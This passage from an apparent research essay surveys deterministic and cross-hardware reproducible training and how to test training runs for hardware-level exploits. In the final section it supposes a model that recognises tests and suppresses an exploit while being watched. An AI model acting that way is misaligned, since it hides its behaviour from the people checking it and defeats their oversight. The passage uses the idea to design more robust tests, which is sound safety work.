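Dalrymple claimed that a laboratory could make machine learning deterministic with no noticeable loss of speed. Recent work largely supports this for training on one kind of machine, but not for training that gives the same result on every kind of machine.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) call a computation deterministic if it repeats exactly on the same machine, and reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware. A deterministic network might still, in principle, be able to distinguish which chip it is running on from how sums round, but reproducibility would rule this out because the rounding would be the same everywhere.

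The ordinary form of determinism now adds fairly little computing time. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares published systems and lists a deterministic version of the training software Megatron Core as only 2% slower than the usual one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese language model, also describes deterministic software for training and use, which the model's developers say adds minimal overhead.

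It is easy to mistake a nondeterministic system for a deterministic one. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reran a language model in the same process and got exactly matching results at only 30% of positions in the text. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, didn't fix the problem. The paper traced it to one implementation of attention, and disabling that implementation made every position match with no loss of speed.

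A model's outputs can also depend on how many other requests the machine is processing, because the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The first widely used fix, from Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, made inference 1.6 to 2.1 times slower, according to Rhyner and colleagues. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a later method that also makes the outputs independent of how many GPUs share the model, and adds 22–63% to inference time. This method matters for reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the answers and another trains on them.

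Reproducibility across different hardware slows training more. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat a single update on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get identical bits. They fixed the order of every sum and made all the machines round the same way. Rhyner and colleagues report that training took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as usual.

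Rhyner and colleagues found a way to get identical results from different GPUs with less extra computation for a 4-bit number format. Numbers in this format have so few digits that the chip can usually add them without rounding, in which case the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Their software checks whether a sum was certain to be exact and recalculates it if not. Across 200 updates of a model with 8 billion weights, an AMD GPU and an NVIDIA GPU gave identical results. The method added 12–60% to the time per update for larger inputs and up to 77% for smaller ones. These were short runs on fairly small models, so the added time at the largest scale is unknown.

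Bit-exact training would also make the link-cutting experiment much more powerful. The engineer could start two runs from the same seed, one linked and one cut, and compare the final weights. If the weights match bit for bit, she can conclude without statistics that the flips had no influence on training in that run. If they differ, the first update where the runs diverge is where the flips first affected training.

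### How the tests can mislead

Rare effects are easy to miss. If one training run in 1,000 produces an exploit, a group of 20 runs will contain no example about 98% of the time. Repeating updates on a second machine can also miss rare flaws. If a flaw corrupts 1% of updates, checking 300 of them at random will catch at least one corrupted update about 95% of the time. If it corrupts one in 100,000, an engineer would have to check about 300,000 for the same chance of catching one.

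Testing can also change the behaviour. Extra logging code moves data in memory and may put a harmless row next to the one being hammered. Some circuits Layzell evolved worked only while an oscilloscope was attached. A model that recognises tests might also suppress an exploit during one, which is a reason to use ordinary tasks and measure power and memory errors from outside the program. If execution is deterministic and the prompt contains no sign of the test, the model cannot detect the power meter.

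The largest models are the hardest to test, because no developer will train 40 copies of one. With three runs in each group, the p-value is 0.1 even if the effect appears in every linked run and in none of the cut runs. With four in each group, the same result would give about 0.03. A developer could save money by starting many short runs from one late checkpoint, but these would reveal only selection that happens after that point. Experiments on small models are affordable and should find leaks in the training software, since large runs often use the same code. They are much weaker evidence about planning, because a small model may not be capable of it.
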